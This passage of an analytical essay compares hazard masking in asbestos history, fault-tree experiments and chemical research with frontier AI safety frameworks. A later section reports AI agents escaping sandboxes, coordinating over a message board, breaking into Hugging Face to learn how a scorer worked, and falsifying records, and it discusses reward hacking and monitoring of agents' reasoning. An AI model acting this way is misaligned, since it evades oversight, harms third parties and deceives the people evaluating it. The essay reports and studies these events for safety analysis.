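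We can use the formula to see how little the missing causes counted for in the car experiment. Take the full-tree figures as measures of support. The battery, the fuel system and other engine problems have 53 between them, and "all other problems" has 8. In the tree that kept these three causes, the "other" category got 14 per cent of the delays, which the formula produces if its support was about 9. It now had to cover the starting system, ignition and mischief as well, which had a combined support of 39 when they had their own branches, and this added only about 1. (The calculation assumes that the three visible causes kept their support. They probably did, because their sizes relative to each other hardly changed.)

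The theory also predicts that the effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities. The students estimated frequencies, since they had to divide up 100 delays. A doctor who asks how likely a dust is to cause some disease other than scarring is estimating a probability, and might leave out even more than the students did.

If the theory is right, the remedy is to unpack "other" before estimating it, but people can only unpack causes they can name. The experiment tested whether people remember familiar causes, such as ignition failure, when nobody mentions them, not whether they allow for causes that nobody has thought of. A factory inspector in 1931 could have unpacked "other diseases" into tuberculosis, bronchitis and perhaps lung cancer, but he could not have listed a cancer caused by a few months' exposure. The experiment fits the 1968 limit better,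 because by then the cancers were known but were left out of the calculation.

### Other explanations

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the original result. The first, availability, is that the missing causes did not come to mind. The second, ambiguity, is that it is not always clear which branch a fault belongs to. A driver with a corroded cable might blame the starting system, or the battery if the starting system is not on the list. The third, credibility, is that people trusted whoever drew the tree to include the important causes.

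The experiment's relevance to asbestos depends on which explanation is right. If it was ambiguity, the students were only assigning faults to different categories, and the result has little to do with overconfidence. If it was credibility, they may have been behaving sensibly. The instructions described the tree as showing the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting, though probably not every possibility. A student who knew little about cars could reasonably infer that anything missing was minor. The mechanics are less likely to have made that inference, because they knew from their work how often ignitions fail.

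Credibility would still matter outside the laboratory. An employer who reads an official dust limit may wrongly assume that the experts considered every serious disease, even if he has forgotten nothing himself. But credibility cannot explain why the experts left out a disease, because they wrote the list themselves.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later reported two experiments on the role of expertise. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not fully allow for the missing branches. This agrees with the more generous reading of the mechanics' results. Toxicologists would probably remember more of the diseases that a report left out than students would, though we should not expect them to remember every one.

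### Which chemicals researchers study

The car experiments tested judgement, but the second version of the masking claim is that work on a known hazard takes the place of work on others. To measure where research effort goes, Grandjean, Eriksen and colleagues (2011), in *The Matthew effect in environmental science publication*, used chemicals' registry numbers to count how often articles in 78 environmental science and toxicology journals dealt with each chemical from 2000 to 2009. The 119,636 articles dealt with an average of about six chemicals each.

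The 20 most studied environmental chemicals accounted for 12 per cent of all links between articles and chemicals. Each appeared in between 2,000 and 10,000 articles, and the top ten were all metals except arsenic, a near-metal. Copper came first with 9,573 articles and lead second with 8,926. People have known since antiquity that lead is poisonous.

The researchers compared these with 13 chemicals that the US Environmental Protection Agency had listed in 2006. Industry used them in large quantities, and the agency gave them high priority because it lacked good data on both their hazards and people's exposure. Together the 13 had 352 links in ten years, of which 242 were for 1,3-dichlorobenzene, and five chemicals had none. The list made little difference at first, with 36 links a year before it and 39 a year in the three years after. Triclocarban was the exception, rising from eight links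 in seven years to 35 in the next four.

Grandjean and his colleagues suggest that chemicals attract research because they have already been studied. The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of advantage the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have are given more. The figures are good evidence that the same chemicals stay popular, but weaker evidence that past research on a chemical attracts more. The yearly number of articles on the top 20 rose by 70 per cent over the decade while the total number of links doubled, so their share fell slightly.

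Their formal test is also inconclusive. They plotted the number of links against each chemical's rank, on logarithmic scales, and argued that equal growth rates would produce a straight line. The points formed a curve, which they took as a sign that the leading chemicals had an advantage. But random variation in growth can produce a similar curve even if every chemical's literature has the same average growth rate.

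Researchers stay with what they know for ordinary reasons. Many laboratories own an instrument that measures metals cheaply, and a week's work with it can produce enough results for a paper. Supervisors recommend topics they have studied. Grandjean adds, in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*, that funding agencies also find familiar hazards convenient, because reviewers are easy to find and unwelcome surprises are unlikely. He admits that he has published many papers on lead and mercury, but says that more research on the old hazards was necessary because opponents of controls often pointed to real or alleged uncertainties.

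Scientists can neglect a chemical for any of these reasons without believing it is safe. A scientist can measure lead throughout her career because she has the equipment, while suspecting that another chemical is more harmful. Publication counts show which chemicals scientists studied but not how confident they were that the others were safe, so these counts cannot support the strongest version of the masking claim.

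They do not show much about diversion either, since we cannot tell from them whether the same money or laboratories would have gone to triclocarban if copper had been a less popular subject. Some of the attention to old hazards is also justified because people are still exposed to them. Between 2000 and 2009, 809 articles in these fields had asbestos in their titles, 30 per cent of all such articles published since 1899. Much of Europe had banned asbestos by then, but many existing buildings still contained it.

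The counts also compare one substance with another, whereas the masking claim is about different harms from the same substance. An article on lead might describe a previously unnoticed effect. Researchers long thought that low levels of lead in the blood inhibited an enzyme without affecting health, but later work found serious harm at those levels. Concentrating on a known substance may leave others unstudied and still be a good way to find its other effects. Autopsies on people with asbestosis, for example, revealed lung cancers.

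### Taller chimneys

Sulphur dioxide from burning coal is sometimes offered as a parallel. In the mid-twentieth century, power stations and smelters dealt with foul air in nearby towns partly by building taller chimneys. This worked well for those towns. In the simplest models of how smoke spreads, doubling the release height cuts the highest concentration on the ground to about a quarter. But the chimney still emits the same amount of gas, which stays in the air longer and travels further. More of it turns into acid on the way, and some falls as acid rain hundreds of miles away.

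Air measurements near the power station would have shown that local pollution had fallen. The damage was in lakes and forests where nobody was looking for the effects of pollution from another country, and the Swedish scientist Svante Odén did not link acid rain in Scandinavia to sulphur from Britain and central Europe until the late 1960s. Concern about local pollution had determined where people took measurements. According to the second version of the masking claim, this is how a known hazard can hide another.

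Distance and time could also have hidden the damage from acid rain. Slovic and colleagues use acid rain as an example of how slowly people detect chronic, cumulative effects. They contrast it with accidents to coal miners, which people had long accepted as a consequence of burning coal, but do not mention chimneys. The chemist Robert Angus Smith had written about acid rain in British towns as early as 1872. The European Environment Agency counts sulphur dioxide, along with asbestos, among the cases in which decision-makers effectively ignored warnings. Governments also had little incentive to spend money protecting fish in other countries, even if they understood the chemistry well.

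A tall chimney moves the gas elsewhere and can make the distant damage worse, whereas dust control in an asbestos factory reduced all three diseases among its workers, even though it was designed to prevent only one. A closer parallel to the chimney would be a factory that blew its dust out of the window, which would have protected the spinners but exposed people in the street.

### When one harm makes people suspect others

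A known harm can instead make people more suspicious. People tend to judge a harm more likely when it comes easily to mind, and talking about one danger can make others easier to imagine. In the 1970s, scientists working on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) drew attention to a remote risk that new organisms might escape and cause contamination. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, people at first praised the scientists for acting responsibly. Then speculation grew and the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, until many people discussing the dangers forgot that they were hypothetical. The leaders of the field soon regretted raising the subject.

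This is one episode, and it involved a new technology with no record of safe use. Asbestos was familiar in roofs and theatre curtains in the 1930s, so news of a lung disease among spinners may not have frightened people in the same way. Alarm can also fade. Purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake, then fall steadily as people forget.

In six of the European Environment Agency's case studies, including asbestos, people discovered short-term effects before chronic ones. The agency concludes that it may be prudent for regulators to treat one harmful property as a sign of others. This advice about what people should infer is compatible with the masking claim, which is about what they did infer.

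The advice is useful only if chemicals with a known short-term harm are more likely than those without any known harm to have a hidden long-term one. If half of the first group had a hidden harm, compared with a tenth of the second, a report of skin burns or breathlessness would be a strong reason to look further, but if the proportions were equal it would be no reason to. The agency's cases cannot provide this comparison because it chose hazards that had turned out to be serious, which leaves out chemicals that irritate the eyes and do nothing worse. Making the comparison would require starting with a list of chemicals and their early reports, then checking whether each chemical proved to have a long-term harm.

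The agency warns that the rule does not work in reverse, because long-term harm can occur without any short-term sign. Its examples are BSE, the cattle disease that spread to people, and the halocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. CFCs were less hazardous, in the usual sense, than the chemicals they replaced, and people reasonably thought them safe because they knew of no harm. The agency suggests using persistence as a warning sign in such cases, since a substance that stays in the environment for decades will go on causing any harm it does. Asbestos would have failed that test early on. The agency says people knew for many decades that the permanence of the dust was part of the problem, but efforts to reduce the hazard did not allow for this early enough.

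Even where a known harm leads people to look for others, it may be a poor guide to the dose that causes them. In his chapter for the European Environment Agency, Grandjean lists as a mistaken assumption that short-term effects reflect long-term ones, when the relation between dose and harm can be quite different for each. A regulator who had taken asbestosis as a warning in 1931 might well have looked for other lung diseases, but would have had no reason to look for them in people who had breathed a hundredth as much dust.

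### Precautions and false security

Taking one precaution might make people less willing to take another, which some psychologists call single-action bias. The most relevant example in Slovic and colleagues is flood control. Dams and levees protected people against most floods, which gave them a false sense of security and encouraged them to build on the flood plain. Floods became rarer, but each one did much more damage, and the average yearly loss in dollars rose above its level before the dams were built.

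If a flood every ten years does $10 million of damage, the average loss is $1 million a year. Suppose a levee reduces this to one flood every 50 years, and the town behind it grows until a flood costs $100 million. Each house is safer than before, but the average loss has risen to $2 million a year.

A higher loss does not prove that anyone was overconfident. People who understood the risk perfectly might have built the new buildings if they were worth more to the town than the extra million a year. Towns also grow for reasons unrelated to levees. To separate these explanations, we would need to find out what the residents believed, for instance by asking people behind a new levee how high the water could rise.

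In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates studied the beliefs of people on flood plains. He found that recent floods seemed to "set an upward bound" to the losses that managers thought they should worry about, and that people had trouble imagining floods that had never happened. This is close to the masking claim about asbestosis, in that the worst harm people remember limits the harm they expect. But a larger flood is the same kind of hazard, and Kates did not study whether people who feared floods overlooked different hazards, such as fires.

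Most evidence about precautions has the same problem. A farmer who installs irrigation and then cancels his drought insurance may be overconfident, or he may need the insurance less. A fair test would randomly assign people to take one precaution, then check whether they neglected a second one against a different danger that the first could not reduce. For asbestos, the closest thing to evidence is the Turner & Newall doctor's remark about medical examinations and a false sense of security, which concerned asbestosis.

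### From drivers and mechanics to regulators

Unlike the students in the car experiment, regulators have months to work, can consult specialists, and may have their results criticised, all of which should help them. But expertise does not prevent overconfidence. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range that he thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been one in 128. Their errors were probably not independent, because anything odd about the clay would have misled them all.

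Committees have this problem too. If ten experts all work from the same incomplete list of hazards, the average of their risk estimates leaves out the same things. Averaging does help when their errors are random, because estimates that are too high offset those that are too low, and the result is better than most of the individual estimates. A bigger committee helps with shared omissions only if some members have learned about the missing hazard in a different way, as a doctor in a tuberculosis hospital would have learned about mesothelioma.

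Nuclear power is the best test of how officials use fault trees. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Reactor Safety Study*, which estimated the probability of a core melt. In 1978 a review committee said it was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, though it could not say by how much. A single fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because their control cables ran close together. The systems were supposed to fail independently, so an analyst who gave each its own branch and multiplied the probabilities would have missed the danger. These cases suggest that institutions can make the same sort of mistake as the students. Unlike the students, the Commission had the advantage of a second group of experts, who reviewed its work and said publicly that it was too confident.

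The experiments apply better to the people who used dust limits than to the people who set them. The hygiene society knew about the cancers in 1968 and left them out because it had no figures, not because it forgot them. An inspector or a factory manager a few years later might have seen only the number, much as a student in the experiments saw only a shortened fault tree. Unlike the tree, a dust limit has no line for "all other diseases" to remind him that others might exist.

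## Frontier AI safety frameworks and hazards they do not list

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's plan for preventing severe harm from its most capable AI models. It works rather like a dust limit, in that the company chooses certain hazards, sets a threshold for each, and takes precautions when a model reaches it. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and says that laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

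OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the usual steps. It names hazards that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sets two thresholds for each, called High and Critical. For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It reaches Critical if it can devise new kinds of attack on very well-defended targets given only a general goal. Staff test the model to see which threshold it has reached. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release, and at Critical it needs them during development as well.

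*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, puts capability thresholds first among the features that twelve developers' frameworks share. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company decided in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the first model to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

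### How a hazard gets on the list

OpenAI closely tracks three hazards: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A hazard must meet five criteria to be added to this list. Someone must be able to describe how AI would cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to test for the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, and existing tools must not make it possible on the same scale or at the same cost. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

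The requirement for a test resembles the reasoning behind the 1968 dust limit, which left out cancer because the British Occupational Hygiene Society lacked figures. The requirement is reasonable, since a company can hardly enforce a threshold for something it cannot measure. But whether a hazard is listed then depends partly on how easy it is to test for.

Unlike the society, OpenAI keeps a second list for hazards that do not meet the criteria. It covers models that act for long periods without human direction, hide their abilities during tests, copy themselves and resist shutdown, or undermine the safeguards placed on them. It also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop ways of measuring these abilities, and some of the abilities already affect what it must do. If a model reaches High for any tracked hazard and can undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that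 its safeguards would still work.

Neither list can include a hazard that nobody has thought of. OpenAI says it will review its tracked hazards periodically, or when it learns something significant. It also says it takes advice from academics, other outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. These reviews and outside advice should help with institutional ignorance, but much less with societal ignorance.

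Anthropic's first policy also paired capability levels with required precautions, and early versions concentrated on weapons and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, gives a large role to Risk Reports and includes rules for publishing them and having outsiders review them. A report can discuss a danger that has no threshold, and a reviewer may notice a danger the company has missed. How much outside review helps depends on whom the company selects, since reviewers with the same background as its staff will probably overlook the same things.

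Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, makes risk identification the first step in managing risk. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an unsigned summary of the previous version, lists its hazards as weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, faster AI research and misalignment (AI pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). Google DeepMind (2025) describes its search for risks as "systematic", but even a systematic search can find only what people can imagine or observe. The main change in version 3.1 was a lower tier of thresholds. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these lead to precautions when a risk is significant but not yet critical. This should help the company act sooner on the hazards it lists, but not on hazards it has left out.

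The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the most explicit duty to look for unlisted hazards. Companies that sign it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets the code. The duty gives staff a reason to spend time on unfamiliar hazards, but a company can search conscientiously and still find none.

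### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were running as agents, meaning they could plan and act on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, but agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

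OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

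The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's response to the breach.

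The evidence of what staff knew beforehand therefore comes from OpenAI's own account, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Much of the account is embarrassing to the company, which makes it more believable. The table lists the main warnings as OpenAI describes them.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
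| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents in a cyber test, who were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert, after an outage, led them to a serious compromise of an internal service | They took the service offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A third alert showed unusual use of credentials | They began stopping the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

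Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* emphasises that the behaviour began more than two months before the breach.

### Had anyone thought of it?

People had already thought of the general hazard. Fifteen months before the breach, OpenAI's framework warned that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to control every other risk. The technical report calls reward hacking, or cheating for a better score, a long-standing problem. About a decade earlier, an OpenAI agent playing a boat-racing game had learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

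The form of the Hugging Face attack surprised people. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had wrongly assumed that a few agents had escaped separately to steal the answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she says she was also wrong about how much the agents communicated, how willing they were to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and how hard they tried to falsify their records. OpenAI also calls the coordination unexpected.

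People were wrong about this incident, but they had already thought something like it possible. OpenAI's framework mentioned models colluding with the systems that oversee them. People seem not to have expected hundreds of separate agents to organise themselves so well, and so soon.

The main failure was that OpenAI did not use its existing monitoring software on the tests where the hazard arose. The software checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI already used it on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve some of its monitoring.

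The framework did not rule this out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, points out that cyberattacks were the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. At the High level, OpenAI required those safeguards for large-scale use inside the company, and it is unclear whether a test counted as such use. Also, if a company uses a test to decide which safeguards a model needs, it has to run the test before it knows which safeguards to apply.

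Models rated Critical need safeguards throughout development, but OpenAI did not give any model that rating until September. Either the agents broke into Hugging Face with less than Critical ability, which means the threshold was too high to prevent this kind of harm, or one of the models had already crossed the threshold and the testing was too slow to establish it.

The closest parallel in asbestos history is therefore the insulation workers on ships, whom the 1931 rules left out, rather than mesothelioma before 1960. OpenAI knew that models could cheat and might escape, but it protected its own tests less well than its released products. In both cases, people knew about the hazard but did too little about it in certain places.

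The late May warning looks like institutional ignorance within a single company, because one team had seen the message board and the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand its importance. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue is harder to classify, because the responders had found the message board and OpenAI's account of that day gives no reason for the decision. They may have trusted the sandbox, or thought strange behaviour was normal in a test of hacking ability.

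The strongest version of the masking claim would require evidence that staff dismissed the warning because they believed the hazards on their list were under control. OpenAI does say that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and had set its controls according to its understanding of the threat at the time. If this was false confidence, it was confidence in a precaution against a known hazard, much like the confidence that medical examinations gave asbestos workers.

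### What a passed test shows

According to the 2025 framework, the limitations of OpenAI's models had until then given the company confidence that the models were safe to deploy "in the areas tracked". That phrase is a careful qualification, like the hygiene society's 1968 warning about cancer, but readers who learn only that a model passed its tests may miss it.

Suppose a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous in a way that the company tests for, and a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous in a way that it does not. If the tests catch nine out of ten models with the first kind of danger, passing them reduces that chance to about 1 per cent. The chance of the second kind is still 5 per cent, if the two are unrelated. The total risk has fallen from about 15 per cent to 6, so the company is right to feel more confident, but anyone who thinks that 1 per cent is the whole risk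 has underestimated it by a factor of six. The car experiments suggest that people often make this kind of mistake.

Listed and unlisted dangers are probably related. A model too weak to attack a well-defended computer may also be too weak to cause many unlisted harms, just as less dust in the air means fewer cases of every asbestos disease. This protection is incomplete because an unlisted harm may require less ability than the listed one.

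Precautions can also work against hazards that they were not designed for. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from ordinary cybersecurity monitoring, which probably nobody set up with an agents' message board in mind. Since the breach, OpenAI has required software to monitor agents' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A company is more likely to accept that much extra computing to control a hazard it has publicly promised to control than to guard against unspecified ones, and the same software may also catch other misbehaviour.

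The list arguably helped cause this breach, because OpenAI was running the test to measure a listed hazard, and had reduced its safeguards and set the agents to work on hacking. However, the message board had first appeared in May during ordinary training, when one agent needed a missing file for a task unrelated to hacking and left a note asking others for it. Without the cyber tests, similar behaviour might have continued with fewer people looking at it.

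The breach is now a known hazard, and it could draw attention away from others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the incident, along with the abilities of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the company's work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of models that continually try to reach the internet or contact agents they should not be able to reach. These are sensible tests for a repeat of July's events, but they would be less useful against a model that gave subtly bad advice to the people who rely on it. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may be different and says it gives priority to general methods. It has also held back Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

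### What Zittrain and Doctorow mean by the comparison

People who compare AI with asbestos usually have a different similarity in mind. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, has made the comparison several times. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2020), which he directed, he said that AI in health care, if done badly, could resemble asbestos, which builders used for decades before its widespread harm was apparent. He mentioned image software that classified a cat as guacamole with certainty after students changed a few pixels. He was worried about hidden defects, a concern close to the problem of latency.

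Zittrain later put more emphasis on how widely people were using AI. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), he called it extremely useful and said people were bolting it into all sorts of things. In The Chautauquan Daily's *Jonathan Zittrain discusses governance and eccentricities of AI* (2025), he described it as "wholesale rather than retail". He seems to mean that organisations install AI for people who never chose it, as a builder might put asbestos in a wall before the tenants arrive.

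The writer Cory Doctorow is mainly concerned with jobs and how hard AI will be to remove. Go Make Things' *AI is the asbestos of the web* quotes him as calling AI the asbestos "we are shoveling into the walls of our society". He expects employers to replace people with AI that cannot do their work. He also expects the AI services to close when the financial bubble bursts, after the former staff have retired or moved on. Part of this depends on AI doing the work badly, which is less plausible for some jobs than for others, but an employer could also become dependent on AI that works well. Doctorow can already describe the harm he expects, so his point is about how hard a technology is to remove rather than about harms nobody has thought of yet.

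Their comparisons identify a kind of harm that the frameworks may leave out, though neither of them argues that attention to one AI hazard hides another. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. If doctors gradually lost a skill because software did the work for them, the harm would be slow and hospitals could retrain them, so it might meet neither condition. Mesothelioma would have met the criterion despite its long latency, because nobody can undo the exposure.

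### Feedback and foresight

When the harm is sudden, people can learn from mistakes with AI much faster than they could with asbestos. The first note appeared on 12 May, the agents broke into Hugging Face two months later, and OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. A company can rebuild a sandbox and test it again within weeks, whereas no factory could find out that quickly whether a new fan had prevented cancer.

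Fast feedback still depends on someone noticing the harm. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. AI agents can also tamper with the evidence, which asbestos dust could not do, although asbestos companies sometimes concealed it. METR found that agents looking for ways to fool the scorer had made small falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. Cotra worries that later agents will hide their actions better, so the next serious incident may not give such a clear warning.

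People have also imagined far more of AI's dangers in advance than anyone in 1930 had imagined of asbestos's. This makes a harm that nobody has thought of less likely, though nobody can count the hazards that are still missing. But a company facing dozens of hypothetical dangers has to decide which ones to spend money on before any of them has hurt anyone.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI safety frameworks create false confidence. Researchers could show officials the results of a model's safety tests and ask how likely the model is to cause serious harm. Half of the officials, chosen at random, would also see a list of hazards that the company had not tested for. If the other half gave much lower estimates, this would show that omitting hazards affects people's judgement. As with the car experiments, it would not show which group's estimates were more accurate. To find that out,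 researchers would have to record such estimates for many models and compare them with all the harms that occurred over several years, including those the companies had not listed.
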